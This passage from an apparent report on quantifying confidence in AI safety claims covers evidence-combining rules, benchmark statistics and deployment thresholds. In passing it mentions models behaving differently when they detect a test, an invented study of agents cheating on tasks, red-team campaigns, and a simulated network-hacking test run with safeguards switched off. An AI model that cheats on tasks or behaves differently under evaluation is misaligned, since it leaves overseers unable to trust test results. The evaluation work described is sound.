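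The factor makes sense when it accounts for ways the claim could be true even if a sub-claim is false, as when slow monitoring and a fast revision still add up to seven days. But nobody has a rule for choosing its size. In the shutdown fragment, an f of 2 would turn 0.2 into 0.4, and an f of 4 would turn it into 0.8. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce, and they want assessors to at least justify each one. An evaluator should publish the result with and without the factor.

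In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the calculations mainly for less critical systems, where a developer wants to trade some confidence for a cheaper argument, and for examining leftover doubts. They regard the absolute numbers as unreliable and use them to compare arguments and find weak spots. For example, the calculations give low confidence in aircraft that are in fact very safe. This is partly because the formulas don't account for the way flight controls repeat their own calculations many times a second and have backups, so a small fault often does no damage. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that AI systems may lack the kind of design from which engineers could draw reasons for confidence.

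In August 2025 they withdrew their general recommendation of both rules. They had thought any reasonable estimate would lie between the two rules' results. Their later example contradicts this, since three sub-claims that build on one another combine to 0.76, while the product rule gives 0.61.

### Choosing the rule by how the sub-claims support the claim

Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the rule according to why a claim has several sub-claims. They distinguish three main patterns.

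Sub-claims can form a sequence, as in the shutdown fragment. Each probability is then conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and the assessor multiplies them. In the example, multiplying 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95 gives 0.76.

Sub-claims can also cover separate parts of the problem, such as different hazards or users. The assessor then takes an average of the parts' probabilities, weighted by each part's share of the total risk. If three parts have probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 0.865.

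Finally, two methods can support the same claim, as when engineers both test a program and analyse its code. Doubt remains only where both methods missed something, so the assessor multiplies the doubts. If testing leaves a doubt of 0.05 and analysis a doubt of 0.10, the combined doubt is 0.005 and the probability rises to 0.995. Multiplying the doubts relies heavily on the methods failing independently. For two methods with probabilities of 0.49 each, the rule gives 0.74, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.49, if they cover the same ground, to 0.98, if they cover entirely different ground. Two benchmarks that draw on the same public list of attacks would be close to the lower end.

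Bloomfield and Rushby multiply each of these results by the probability of the side-claim. If assessors are only 90% sure that testing and analysis are different enough, the 0.995 falls to just under 0.90, which is no better than the analysis alone.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to the facts it directly affects. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the facts that point to it, and software combines the tables. The example above of strict and lenient assessors is a small network, with an arrow from the assessor's type to each of the three verdicts. A network can therefore represent dependence that the product rule leaves out.

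The table doubles in length with each yes-or-no sub-claim, so a claim that depends on seven of them needs 2⁷ = 128 rows. Noisy-AND and noisy-OR are shortcuts that need only about one number for each sub-claim. Suppose a company argues that the risk of its assistant giving out poison recipes is acceptable because its filter is reliable, with probability 0.9, and its staff spot misuse quickly, with probability 0.8. If the two are independent and both are strictly necessary, the probability of "acceptable" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

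With a noisy-AND, a failed sub-claim lowers the probability of "acceptable" without reducing it to zero. Suppose that this probability is 1 if both sub-claims are true, that a bad filter multiplies it by 0.2 and that slow staff multiply it by 0.5. Then

P(A) = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

With a noisy-OR, each safeguard has its own chance of being enough. Suppose a reliable filter makes the risk acceptable with probability 0.7 and quick staff do so with probability 0.4, each regardless of the other. The risk is unacceptable only if neither is enough, so

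P(A) = 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.4) = 1 − 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 0.75

A panel can estimate each extra number by considering a question such as how probable it is that the risk is acceptable if the filter is bad but the staff are quick. Each number is a value of P(A | x), where x is the state of the safeguards. The shortcuts assume that the safeguards don't interact. If quick staff are useless without the filter's alerts, the evaluator needs the full four-row table.

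Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for an argument that a program is correct because it passed its tests. The network drew attention to the test oracle, which decides whether a test has passed. In the original argument, the oracle's correctness was only an assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their probabilities were "plucked from the air" and value the exercise for making people think about how the claims depend on one another. They also warn against generating a network automatically from an argument, because the argument doesn't contain those dependencies.

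### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. For the filter, she might put 0.80 on "reliable", 0.05 on "unreliable" and 0.15 on "can't tell". Her belief in "reliable" is then 0.80, and its plausibility, which is one minus her belief in "unreliable", is 0.95. For the staff, she might put 0.70 on "quick", 0.10 on "slow" and 0.20 on "can't tell", which gives "quick" a belief of 0.70 and a plausibility of 0.90.

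If the two bodies of evidence are independent and the company needs both safeguards, she multiplies the two beliefs together and the two plausibilities together, which gives a range from 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. As with Dubois and Prade's two coins, a wide range indicates thin evidence. This method requires an extra number for each sub-claim and a decision about how to combine sources that address the same question.

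Dempster's rule for combining sources discards the conflict between them and rescales what remains. This can give absurd results, an objection that goes back to Zadeh. To adapt his example to deployment, suppose one reviewer puts 0.99 on "acceptable" and 0.01 on "borderline", and another puts 0.99 on "unacceptable" and 0.01 on "borderline". They overlap only on "borderline", so the rule gives it a belief of 1, although both reviewers thought it very unlikely. Theorists have proposed many replacement rules. Bloomfield and Rushby see so many alternatives as a sign that the matter is unsettled, and they don't recommend Dempster-Shafer theory for Assurance 2.0. The theory's ranges can still be useful for a single sub-claim with little evidence, but a simple count is safer for combining the verdicts of assessors who disagree.

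### Decisive failures and offsetting strengths

These rules differ most in whether one bad result is enough to make the verdict unfavorable. The table shows the results of five of them for the sub-claims in Bloomfield and Rushby's example and for an invented set in which one sub-claim is very weak.

| Rule | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | 0.03 |
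| Product | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Smallest value | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Plain average | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | 0.9999 |

The weak sub-claim decides the result under the first three rules, but the strong ones make up for it under the last two. Graydon and Holloway criticised offsetting rules with a similar example in which 19 strong sub-claims hide one that is nearly hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the logical check would already have rejected that sub-claim. Their reply works for a sub-claim with a probability of 0.05, but one at 0.6 might pass the check and then barely lower the average.

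An average also depends on how the list is divided. Graydon and Holloway take two sub-claims at 0.95 and 0.50, whose average is 0.725. Splitting the stronger one into ten, each still at 0.95, raises the average to 0.91. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a proper argument has natural divisions. But a developer that wants a good score has a motive to choose divisions that raise it, so the evaluator should fix the list and the weights before anyone sees the results.

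Version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chat assistants with prompts in 12 categories of hazard, from defamation to weapons of mass harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Specialised models judge whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules, and people check a small share of these judgements. The assistant receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", for each hazard and another overall. The grading compares assistants with a reference system, so a grade depends partly on how other models perform.

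An overall grade is easy to read but can hide a high failure rate in one category. For example, an assistant might give rule-breaking answers to 0.1% of prompts in each of 11 categories and to 5% in a twelfth, weapons. With equal numbers of prompts per category, its overall rate would be about 0.5%. That is half the rate of a reference system that fails on 1% of prompts in every category, but the assistant's rate on weapons is five times as high as the reference system's. The result also depends on which reference system is used. If a new one has an overall rate of 0.25%, the same assistant goes from half the reference rate to double it, although the risk to its users hasn't changed.

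An evaluator who wants P(A | x) should therefore use the absolute rates for the separate hazards as the condition, and treat the overall grade as a summary. Making all 12 hazards decisive, so that failing any one means rejection, would be severe. Even if the panel accepted the system on each hazard with probability 0.95, the probability of accepting it on all 12 would be 0.54 if the verdicts were independent, and could be as low as 0.40 if they were not. Making only a few hazards decisive, such as help with weapons or the sexual exploitation of children, and letting the panel weigh the others together is more sensible. A low rate of bad financial advice can reasonably make up for a slightly high rate of defamation, but not for helping someone poison people.

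## How far a benchmark result can move the judgement

Failure rates for separate hazards usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark result affects the judgement of "acceptable" only indirectly, by changing the evaluator's belief about the rate x, which the total-probability formula uses to calculate the probability of A. The result doesn't change the panel's curve, P(A | x).

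A good result can leave the judgement almost unchanged, either because it is weak evidence about the rate or because the panel would give much the same answer at every rate the evaluator still considers possible. If only two rates are possible, the change in the probability of A is the difference between the panel's probabilities of acceptance at those rates, multiplied by the change in the probability of the lower rate. Suppose the panel accepts the lower rate with probability 0.90 and the higher rate with probability 0.85, and the evaluator thinks the two rates equally likely. Even a test that showed with certainty that the lower rate was correct would raise the probability of A only from 0.875 to 0.90.

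### A clean result on 520 prompts

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to any of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to calculate what such a result is worth:

1. A model with a harmful-answer rate of p answers one prompt harmlessly with probability 1 − p.
2. It answers n independent prompts harmlessly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
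3. The likelihood ratio compares this probability at a higher rate, p₁, with the same probability at a lower rate, p₀:

LR = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Kaur compares a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% with half that rate, since safety reports often claim a 50% improvement. A model with a rate of 0.1% gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.05% does so 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Both models would probably pass, so passing is only slight evidence for the lower rate.

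Kaur names the two hypotheses "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" but defines them as rates. The step from a rate to "acceptable" still belongs to the panel. Suppose the harm is a grave one, such as usable instructions for a poison, and the panel accepts a rate of 0.05% with probability 0.9 but a rate of 0.1% with probability only 0.3. If the two rates are equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is 0.60. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which lowers its probability from 0.50 to about 0.435. The new probability of A is

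0.565 × 0.9 + 0.435 × 0.3 ≈ 0.64

Finding no harmful outputs in 520 attempts raises the probability of A by only 0.04, though the result sounds much stronger. A single harmful output among the 520 would have multiplied the odds of the higher rate by 1.54 and lowered the probability of A to 0.54.

At low rates, the likelihood ratio is roughly e^(−n(p₁ − p₀)), where n(p₁ − p₀) is the expected number of extra harmful answers at the higher rate. Here that number is 520 × 0.0005 = 0.26, so the test would show a difference between the two rates only about once in every four runs and can't separate them well.

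Kaur adds that rescoring can't strengthen the evidence. Converting the same 520 answers into a letter grade or a place on a leaderboard can lose information but can't add any.

### Common harms and rare ones

A clean result on the same 520 prompts is strong evidence when the rates being compared are higher. A tester would expect about five harmful answers at a rate of 1%, and between two and three at 0.5%. A clean result is unlikely at either rate but much less likely at 1%, so it divides the odds of the higher rate by almost 14. If the panel's answers were again 0.9 for the lower rate and 0.3 for the higher, the probability of A would rise from 0.60 to 0.86.

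The table shows how many clean prompts an evaluator needs to tell each rate from half that rate. The prompt counts come from Kaur, and the second column uses the invented panel answers of 0.9 and 0.3.

| Odds of the higher rate | P(A), starting from 0.60 | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halved | 0.70 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
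| Cut tenfold | 0.85 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 0.89 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many prompts, so any budget is too small for sufficiently rare harms. Kaur calls the most that one result can shift the odds within a budget the "evidential ceiling". With Kaur's example limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms too rare for the budget, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

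Such rates are not negligible. An assistant that receives a million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000 gives ten harmful answers daily. But Kaur does not claim that any particular hazard, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the line. The true rates are contested and mostly unmeasured.

The position of the line depends more on the number of prompts than on the choice to compare each rate with half that rate. Comparing each rate with zero instead would lower the line only to about 0.7 in 100,000. Software could write ten million prompts, which would lower the line a hundredfold if the prompts were independent, but scoring the answers would then become the obstacle. If a grading program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, ten million prompts produce about 10,000 false alarms, and somebody has to read all the flagged answers to find any that are harmful.

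A stricter scoring rule can also put a hazard above the threshold, because counting borderline answers as harmful raises the rate of harmful answers. The evaluator then has to consult the panel again, because members who accepted a rate of 0.01% for complete poison recipes have not yet judged a rate of 0.5% for answers that only touch on poisons.

Even a weak clean result supports an upper bound. With no harmful answers in 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. Developers can publish this bound without extra work, and it doesn't require choosing two rates to compare. An evaluator can also look it up on the panel's curve. For the chat assistant discussed earlier, with its milder harms, the bell curve fitted to the panel's cut-offs gives an acceptance probability of about 0.60 at 0.57%. This probability is cautious because the true rate is probably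 lower than the bound.

The assistant example also shows that a modest benchmark can move the judgement substantially when the disputed rates are fairly common. The assistant's possible rates were 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probability of acceptance was 0.69. A further 520 clean prompts would raise the probability of the 0.1% rate to about 0.93 and the probability of acceptance to 0.88. Another 5,000 prompts could add hardly anything. Two of the panel's 20 members reject even a rate of 0.1%, so the probability of acceptance cannot rise above 0.90 unless a test result makes a still lower rate credible.

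### When one harmful answer outweighs a clean sheet

If the assistant gave one harmful answer to those 520 prompts, the probability of acceptance would still rise, from 0.69 to about 0.80. One failure is fewer than the evaluator would expect at a rate of 0.5% or 1%, so it favours the 0.1% rate.

Kaur works out when a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. If 520 prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate from half that rate, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.13%. No failures is the stronger evidence above that rate, and one failure below it. At 0.01%, one failure is about 26 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

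Kaur counts the finding for common harms in favour of benchmarks, since at a rate of 1% a result with no failures carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. That is correct, but it is easy to misread as meaning that a result with no failures would outweigh contrary evidence from a failure. Above a rate of about 0.27%, a single failure in 520 prompts is also evidence for the lower rate. At 1%, no failures cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold, and one failure cuts them about sevenfold.

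For some hazards, a rate is the wrong condition. A panel may regard a working recipe for a nerve agent as decisive, however rarely the model gives one. The condition is then whether the model can produce the recipe at all, by any method of asking. One reproduced recipe is strong evidence that it can. If the testers' procedure would wrongly report a recipe only 1% of the time, Kaur's formula gives a likelihood ratio of 100. Finding no recipe in 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a model that can produce the recipe but rarely does would probably give the same result.

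### Prompts that repeat one another

All of these figures assume that the prompts are independent, meaning that once the rate is known, the result on one prompt gives no information about the result on another. Benchmark writers often break this assumption by rewording a few dozen templates many times each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts can amount to far fewer independent trials.

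The standard correction is the one used earlier for assessors with correlated errors, applied here within each family of similar prompts. If the prompts come in families of average size m, and the correlation between results within a family is ρ, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 520 prompts in families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 274. The likelihood ratio moves from 0.77 to about 0.87, and the clean result on the poison question raises the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.62 instead of 0.64. With families of 25, the effective number is about 153 and the probability rises to 0.61. Kaur treats these conversions as rough guides and recommends modelling the correlation directly, but the evidence is weaker under both approaches.

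Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial. Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2 described a test of 328 prompts, four of which drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Taking each prompt as one trial, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive responses. About half of the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which shows that responses to the same prompt can differ but still depend heavily on the prompt's difficulty.

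Kaur reviewed nine such reports from leading developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between prompts. A panel that receives only a percentage can't tell whether a clean result should count as 520 trials or 150.

### A sharper test instead of a longer one

The formula does not require a fixed list of prompts. An evaluator can replace the two harmful-answer rates with the probability that a given procedure succeeds against a model of each kind. The procedure might be a campaign in which a skilled tester changes tactics in response to the model's replies.

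In Kaur's illustration, a campaign gets harmful output from 90% of models with elevated risk and 10% of models with acceptable risk. If it fails against the model under review, the likelihood ratio for elevated over acceptable risk is 0.10/0.90, or about 0.11. To match this, a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful output, if elevated-risk models produce harmful output on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable-risk models on 0.05%. If a panel again puts the probability of A at 0.9 for a model with acceptable risk and 0.3 for one with elevated risk, one failed campaign raises the overall probability of A from 0.60 to 0.84.

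The size of the update depends on the gap between the two success rates. If the same campaign also succeeded against 85% of the acceptable models, its failure would give a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and the probability of A would rise only to 0.66. Testers usually report an attack's success rate against vulnerable models, which is 90% in both cases, so a reader can't tell from that figure alone which campaign they used.

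Kaur invented these percentages to show the structure, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure the success rate against risky models, testers need a model they know has the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but seldom publish how often their tests detect the ability. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to obtain, because the panel is still deciding which models are acceptable. The evaluator can avoid this circularity by comparing two precisely defined groups, such as models that can explain how to make a certain poison and models that can't.

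The comparison with 4,400 prompts also favours campaigns. A tester probably couldn't succeed against 90% of models with a rate of 0.1% but only 10% of those with a rate of 0.05%, because such models behave almost identically. A campaign could plausibly separate two conditions sharply when they differ a great deal, as when one model knows the recipe and the other doesn't.

A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the tester sends, because each attempt builds on the last. For a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with another tester who knows nothing of the first campaign. Counting a hundred attempts as a hundred independent trials could make one failed campaign look like overwhelming evidence of safety.

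### From test prompts to real use

So far, "the rate" has meant the rate on prompts like those in the test. If the panel is judging real use, the evaluator also needs to argue that real prompts resemble the test prompts. Kaur uses a simple example to show why statistics can't supply that argument. Suppose a model fails only on requests in Portuguese, which make up 0.01% of the test but most of the queries in actual use. The model can easily pass the test and still fail on most real queries.

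Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chat assistants. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are badly designed, because most of the real queries were ordinary, and attack prompts should differ from requests for recipes and homework help. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could provide a fairer comparison, and thinks the field needs such a collection more than it needs longer benchmarks.

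A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The wider field relies heavily on the kind of number that Kaur analyses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use pass-fail shares as their only or main measure. They searched a preprint library and papers from major conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness for words such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy" together with "benchmark". They read the papers in batches until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, after about 160, then continued to 210 as a check. Their sample was not random, and they describe their counts as indications of a trend.

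Pass-fail shares leave out how bad each failure is. Severity mattered in the earlier example of the poison instructions, where the panel's acceptance fell by more than half although the failure rate stayed the same. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. By the researchers' count, 143 of the benchmarks test only a single exchange, so they can't detect harms that develop over a long conversation.

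### Adjusting for how often people ask

Benchmarks typically include many prompts about each hazard, however rarely users raise it. Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment:

harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries about the hazard

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares of real queries come from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations.

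| Hazard | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 1,150 |

(In the main text of the paper, the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content are in each other's rows. The figures above follow the appendix, which agrees with the formula.)

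On the benchmark, the model's failure rates for violence and sexual content are similar, at about 15% and 19%. After the adjustment, failures on sexual content are almost ten times as frequent as failures on violence. The ratio of sexual content failures to self-harm failures grows from about 9 to about 1,000.

These estimates are rough because the formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful and assumes that people's real queries about a hazard resemble the test prompts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not resemble those of another product. The estimates also don't account for severity, and one answer that encourages a suicide could matter more to a panel than a thousand explicit stories.

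The adjustment partly gets around Kaur's ceiling. The model fails on self-harm in about one query in 100,000, which is below Kaur's threshold for a budget of 100,000 prompts, so testers who sampled ordinary queries would learn almost nothing about these failures. But this rate is the product of two larger ones, a failure rate of about 2% on self-harm prompts and a 0.05% share of such prompts among all queries. A benchmark of a few hundred varied prompts can estimate the failure rate, and the company's own logs can supply the share. The method doesn't work for hazards where the model almost never fails even on the most dangerous prompts, because the conditional rate is then also too small to estimate.

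The number of users can matter as much as the failure rate. Yu and colleagues tested assistants on conversations in which American teenagers disclosed mental-health problems. In the scenarios about suicide attempts resulting in injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave substandard responses 12.5% of the time. The researchers still estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of teenage use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The estimate depends on several assumptions, including how often teenagers ask for mental-health advice.

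An evaluator should choose one of these measures before asking the panel. A rate per test prompt, a rate per real query and a yearly total are different precise conditions, and a panel member who accepts a rate of 0.1% per test prompt may not accept 10,000 harmful answers a year. The evaluator can't use a curve based on the panel's answers about one measure to judge a result expressed in another.

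### Close scores and different behaviour

Recent results show that a single score can mislead about a model's ability as well as its safety. Misjudging ability matters for "acceptable" because the tiers in the European Code of Practice depend mainly on what a model can do.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index. Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An evaluator who took the index as x would know which models rank highest, but not whether any of them can do a job to a usable standard.

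Partial scores on such tasks also need interpretation. In an earlier round, the previous versions of both models averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this meant meeting 65% of the items on a grading list, and that they would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it. A pass-fail rule would therefore have given the same outputs 0%. Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then treated those failures as a finding about the models.

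On another test, a benchmark of professional assignments called Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's 113, so the comparison isn't exact. Epoch's tasks are much closer to real work but far fewer. The October round had 11 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so a single task can move the average by up to nine points, and small differences between models mean little.

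An index can also hide offsetting strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores for the previous versions of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A panel worried about automated hacking should see the software score.

The surrounding software can change how models rank, too. ShellBench tests AI agents on everyday tasks such as managing email, bills and calendars. GPT-6 Astra did better on it than Fable 5.2 in one software environment and worse in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, which a tester who checked only the result would have missed. The precise condition therefore has to name the tools and permissions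 the agent will have, as well as the model.

### Large differences between models

A benchmark difference can also be too large to dismiss. In an invented example, a tester runs three AI agents through 25 scenarios that tempt them to cheat on a task. The first agent cheats in 1% of runs, the second in 4% and the third in 60%.

Under Kaur's formula, ten independent runs without cheating would favour a cheating rate of 1% over one of 60% by a factor of about 8,600. Favouring 1% over 4% by a factor of ten would take about 75 such runs. Runs of the same scenario aren't independent, so the 25 scenarios limit how finely anyone can rank the two better agents, but they are easily enough to distinguish an agent that rarely cheats from one that usually does.

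If a panel's curve falls anywhere between 1% and 60%, the result should change the judgement substantially. The evaluator still has to argue that the scenarios resemble the planned use. An agent that cheats in 4% of scenarios built to measure cheating may cheat more or less often when it prepares a company's accounts, and the panel has to decide what rate it would tolerate there.

### A simulated network that a model always beats

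Other tests check for a dangerous ability instead of measuring a failure rate. Testers can safely stage hacking attacks on a simulated computer network. Suppose a model breaks into a well-protected simulated network in every run, without human help.

Success on a test like this is much stronger evidence than a list of prompts with no failures. A model without advanced hacking ability would almost never succeed, so the likelihood ratio in favour of that ability is very large.

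The conditions of the test still limit which claims it supports. Suppose that three of them made the attack easier:

- The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, so the result is no evidence about how often the public version would refuse to help an attacker.
- Nobody was defending the network. A security team might have noticed the attack and stopped it.
- The model started with login details that a real attacker would have to steal, and the result doesn't establish that it could have obtained them itself.

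Given the result, the probability that the model can attack a hardened but undefended network from that starting point is close to 1. The result hardly changes the probabilities that the safeguards hold or that defenders would react in time. A panel that treats the first claim as decisive should reject a release without safeguards. If a panel would accept strong hacking ability behind reliable safeguards, it needs a separate test with the safeguards on.

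As with the puzzles in the Cybench pilot, a perfect score also leaves the upper limit of the model's ability unknown.

### What benchmarks do well

Kaur thinks critics overcorrect when they conclude from these weaknesses that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur compares the field to medicine, where regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, they kept trials but began to require that each be large enough to support the claim based on it.

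The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they detect common harms well. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, it has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without one. A tester can run that many in an afternoon, whereas a panel of experts may need weeks to reach a less certain estimate. Many failures that users meet, such as careless medical advice or insults, are probably common enough to detect this way.

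Benchmarks are also repeatable, unlike an expert's first impression. A regulator who doubts a developer's figure can run the same prompts with the same scoring rule, and the developer can rerun them after each update to see whether a fix has broken something else. This requires the developer to record the details. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks, judged one verified and three flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four.

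The same prompts can be used to compare models, though this takes more prompts than people tend to assume. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%. Giving both models identical prompts helps if they tend to fail on the same ones, because the evaluator can then look only at the prompts where their results differ. A small gap on a leaderboard is still weak evidence that one model is safer, but detecting a gap as large as 1% versus 60% takes very few prompts.

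An evaluator can also work out the value of a benchmark before running it. The calculation needs the panel's answers and a starting probability for each disputed rate, plus a realistic estimate of how many independent prompts the benchmark contains. If the best possible result would raise the probability of A only from 0.60 to 0.64, the testers can spend the money on a skilled campaign or a study of real queries instead.

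## Turning the probability into a deployment decision

### The break-even probability

However carefully an evaluator has estimated P(A | E), somebody still has to decide whether it is high enough. The simplest rule compares gains with losses. Suppose that deploying a system whose risk is acceptable gains G, deploying one whose risk is unacceptable loses L, and holding the system back gains and loses nothing. Writing p for P(A | E), the expected value of deploying is

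pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if

p > L / (L + G)

If L is nine times G, the threshold for deployment is 0.9. The chat assistant's probability of 0.69 is well below that, and deploying it would have an expected value of 0.69G − 0.31 × 9G = −2.1G. At 0.69, the expected gains and losses balance when L is about 2.2 times G (0.69/0.31), so the company should deploy only if it can defend a lower ratio.

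The same arithmetic can be used to calculate what further testing is worth. With the bar at 0.9, the best result a test could give is a rate of 0.1%. The panel accepts that rate with probability 0.90, so the company would only break even by deploying, and it would do better to improve the assistant than to keep testing it. If L were four times G, the bar would be 0.8. A test that revealed the exact rate would have a 50% chance of finding 0.1%, and deploying at that rate would have an expected value of 0.9G − 0.1 × 4G = 0.5G. The test would therefore be worth 0.5 × 0.5G = 0.25G, which is the most the company should pay for it.

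The rule compares only two options. A company could also release the assistant to a few thousand users first. If that reduces G and L by the same factor, the probability threshold stays the same, but the possible loss is smaller and the company learns how people use the system.

### Doubt about the rate and doubt about the line

The rule can mislead because it treats "acceptable" as a hidden fact that determines whether the company gains G or loses L. Suppose tests have established that the assistant's rate is 0.5%, which 12 of the 20 assessors accept. The formula treats the other 8 assessors' rejection as a 40% chance of losing L. But a rate of 0.5% does the same harm whether or not an assessor accepts it. The assessors disagree about whether the benefits justify that harm, so in effect they disagree about G and L. More testing won't settle this, so the company has to ask who is entitled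 to decide what rate is acceptable.

The assistant's 0.69 mixes both kinds of doubt, and an evaluator can separate them using variance, a measure of spread. A yes-or-no verdict with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), here 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.214. If everyone knew the rate, the average variance left over would be

0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.159

About three quarters of the doubt is therefore about the line, and only a quarter is about the rate.

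One way to make the rule usable again is to fix the panel's voting rule in advance. If a simple majority is enough, the panel accepts rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and the probability that it would accept the assistant on learning the true rate is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If acceptance takes two thirds of the panel, it accepts only 0.1%, and the probability is 0.5. With a bar of 0.75 and the same tests and opinions, the company would deploy under the first voting rule but not the second, so whoever picks the voting rule is making part of the deployment decision.

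### A probability inside the claim and confidence in the claim

Some safety claims already contain a probability, such as "the chance of harm above X is at most Z". An evaluator's confidence that such a claim is true is separate from the probability stated in it. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny and whose past forecasts of this kind were right 95% of the time. The forecast is about the weather, while the 95% measures how far to trust the forecasting. Developers rarely have records like the forecaster's, because they have made few safety claims and often never learn whether those claims were true.

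Barrett and colleagues write the overall belief that a system is safe as a function of both probabilities but don't specify the function. A simple bound shows how the two interact. Let c be the confidence in the claim and q the probability of the harm if the claim is false. The overall probability of harm is then at most

cZ + (1 − c)q

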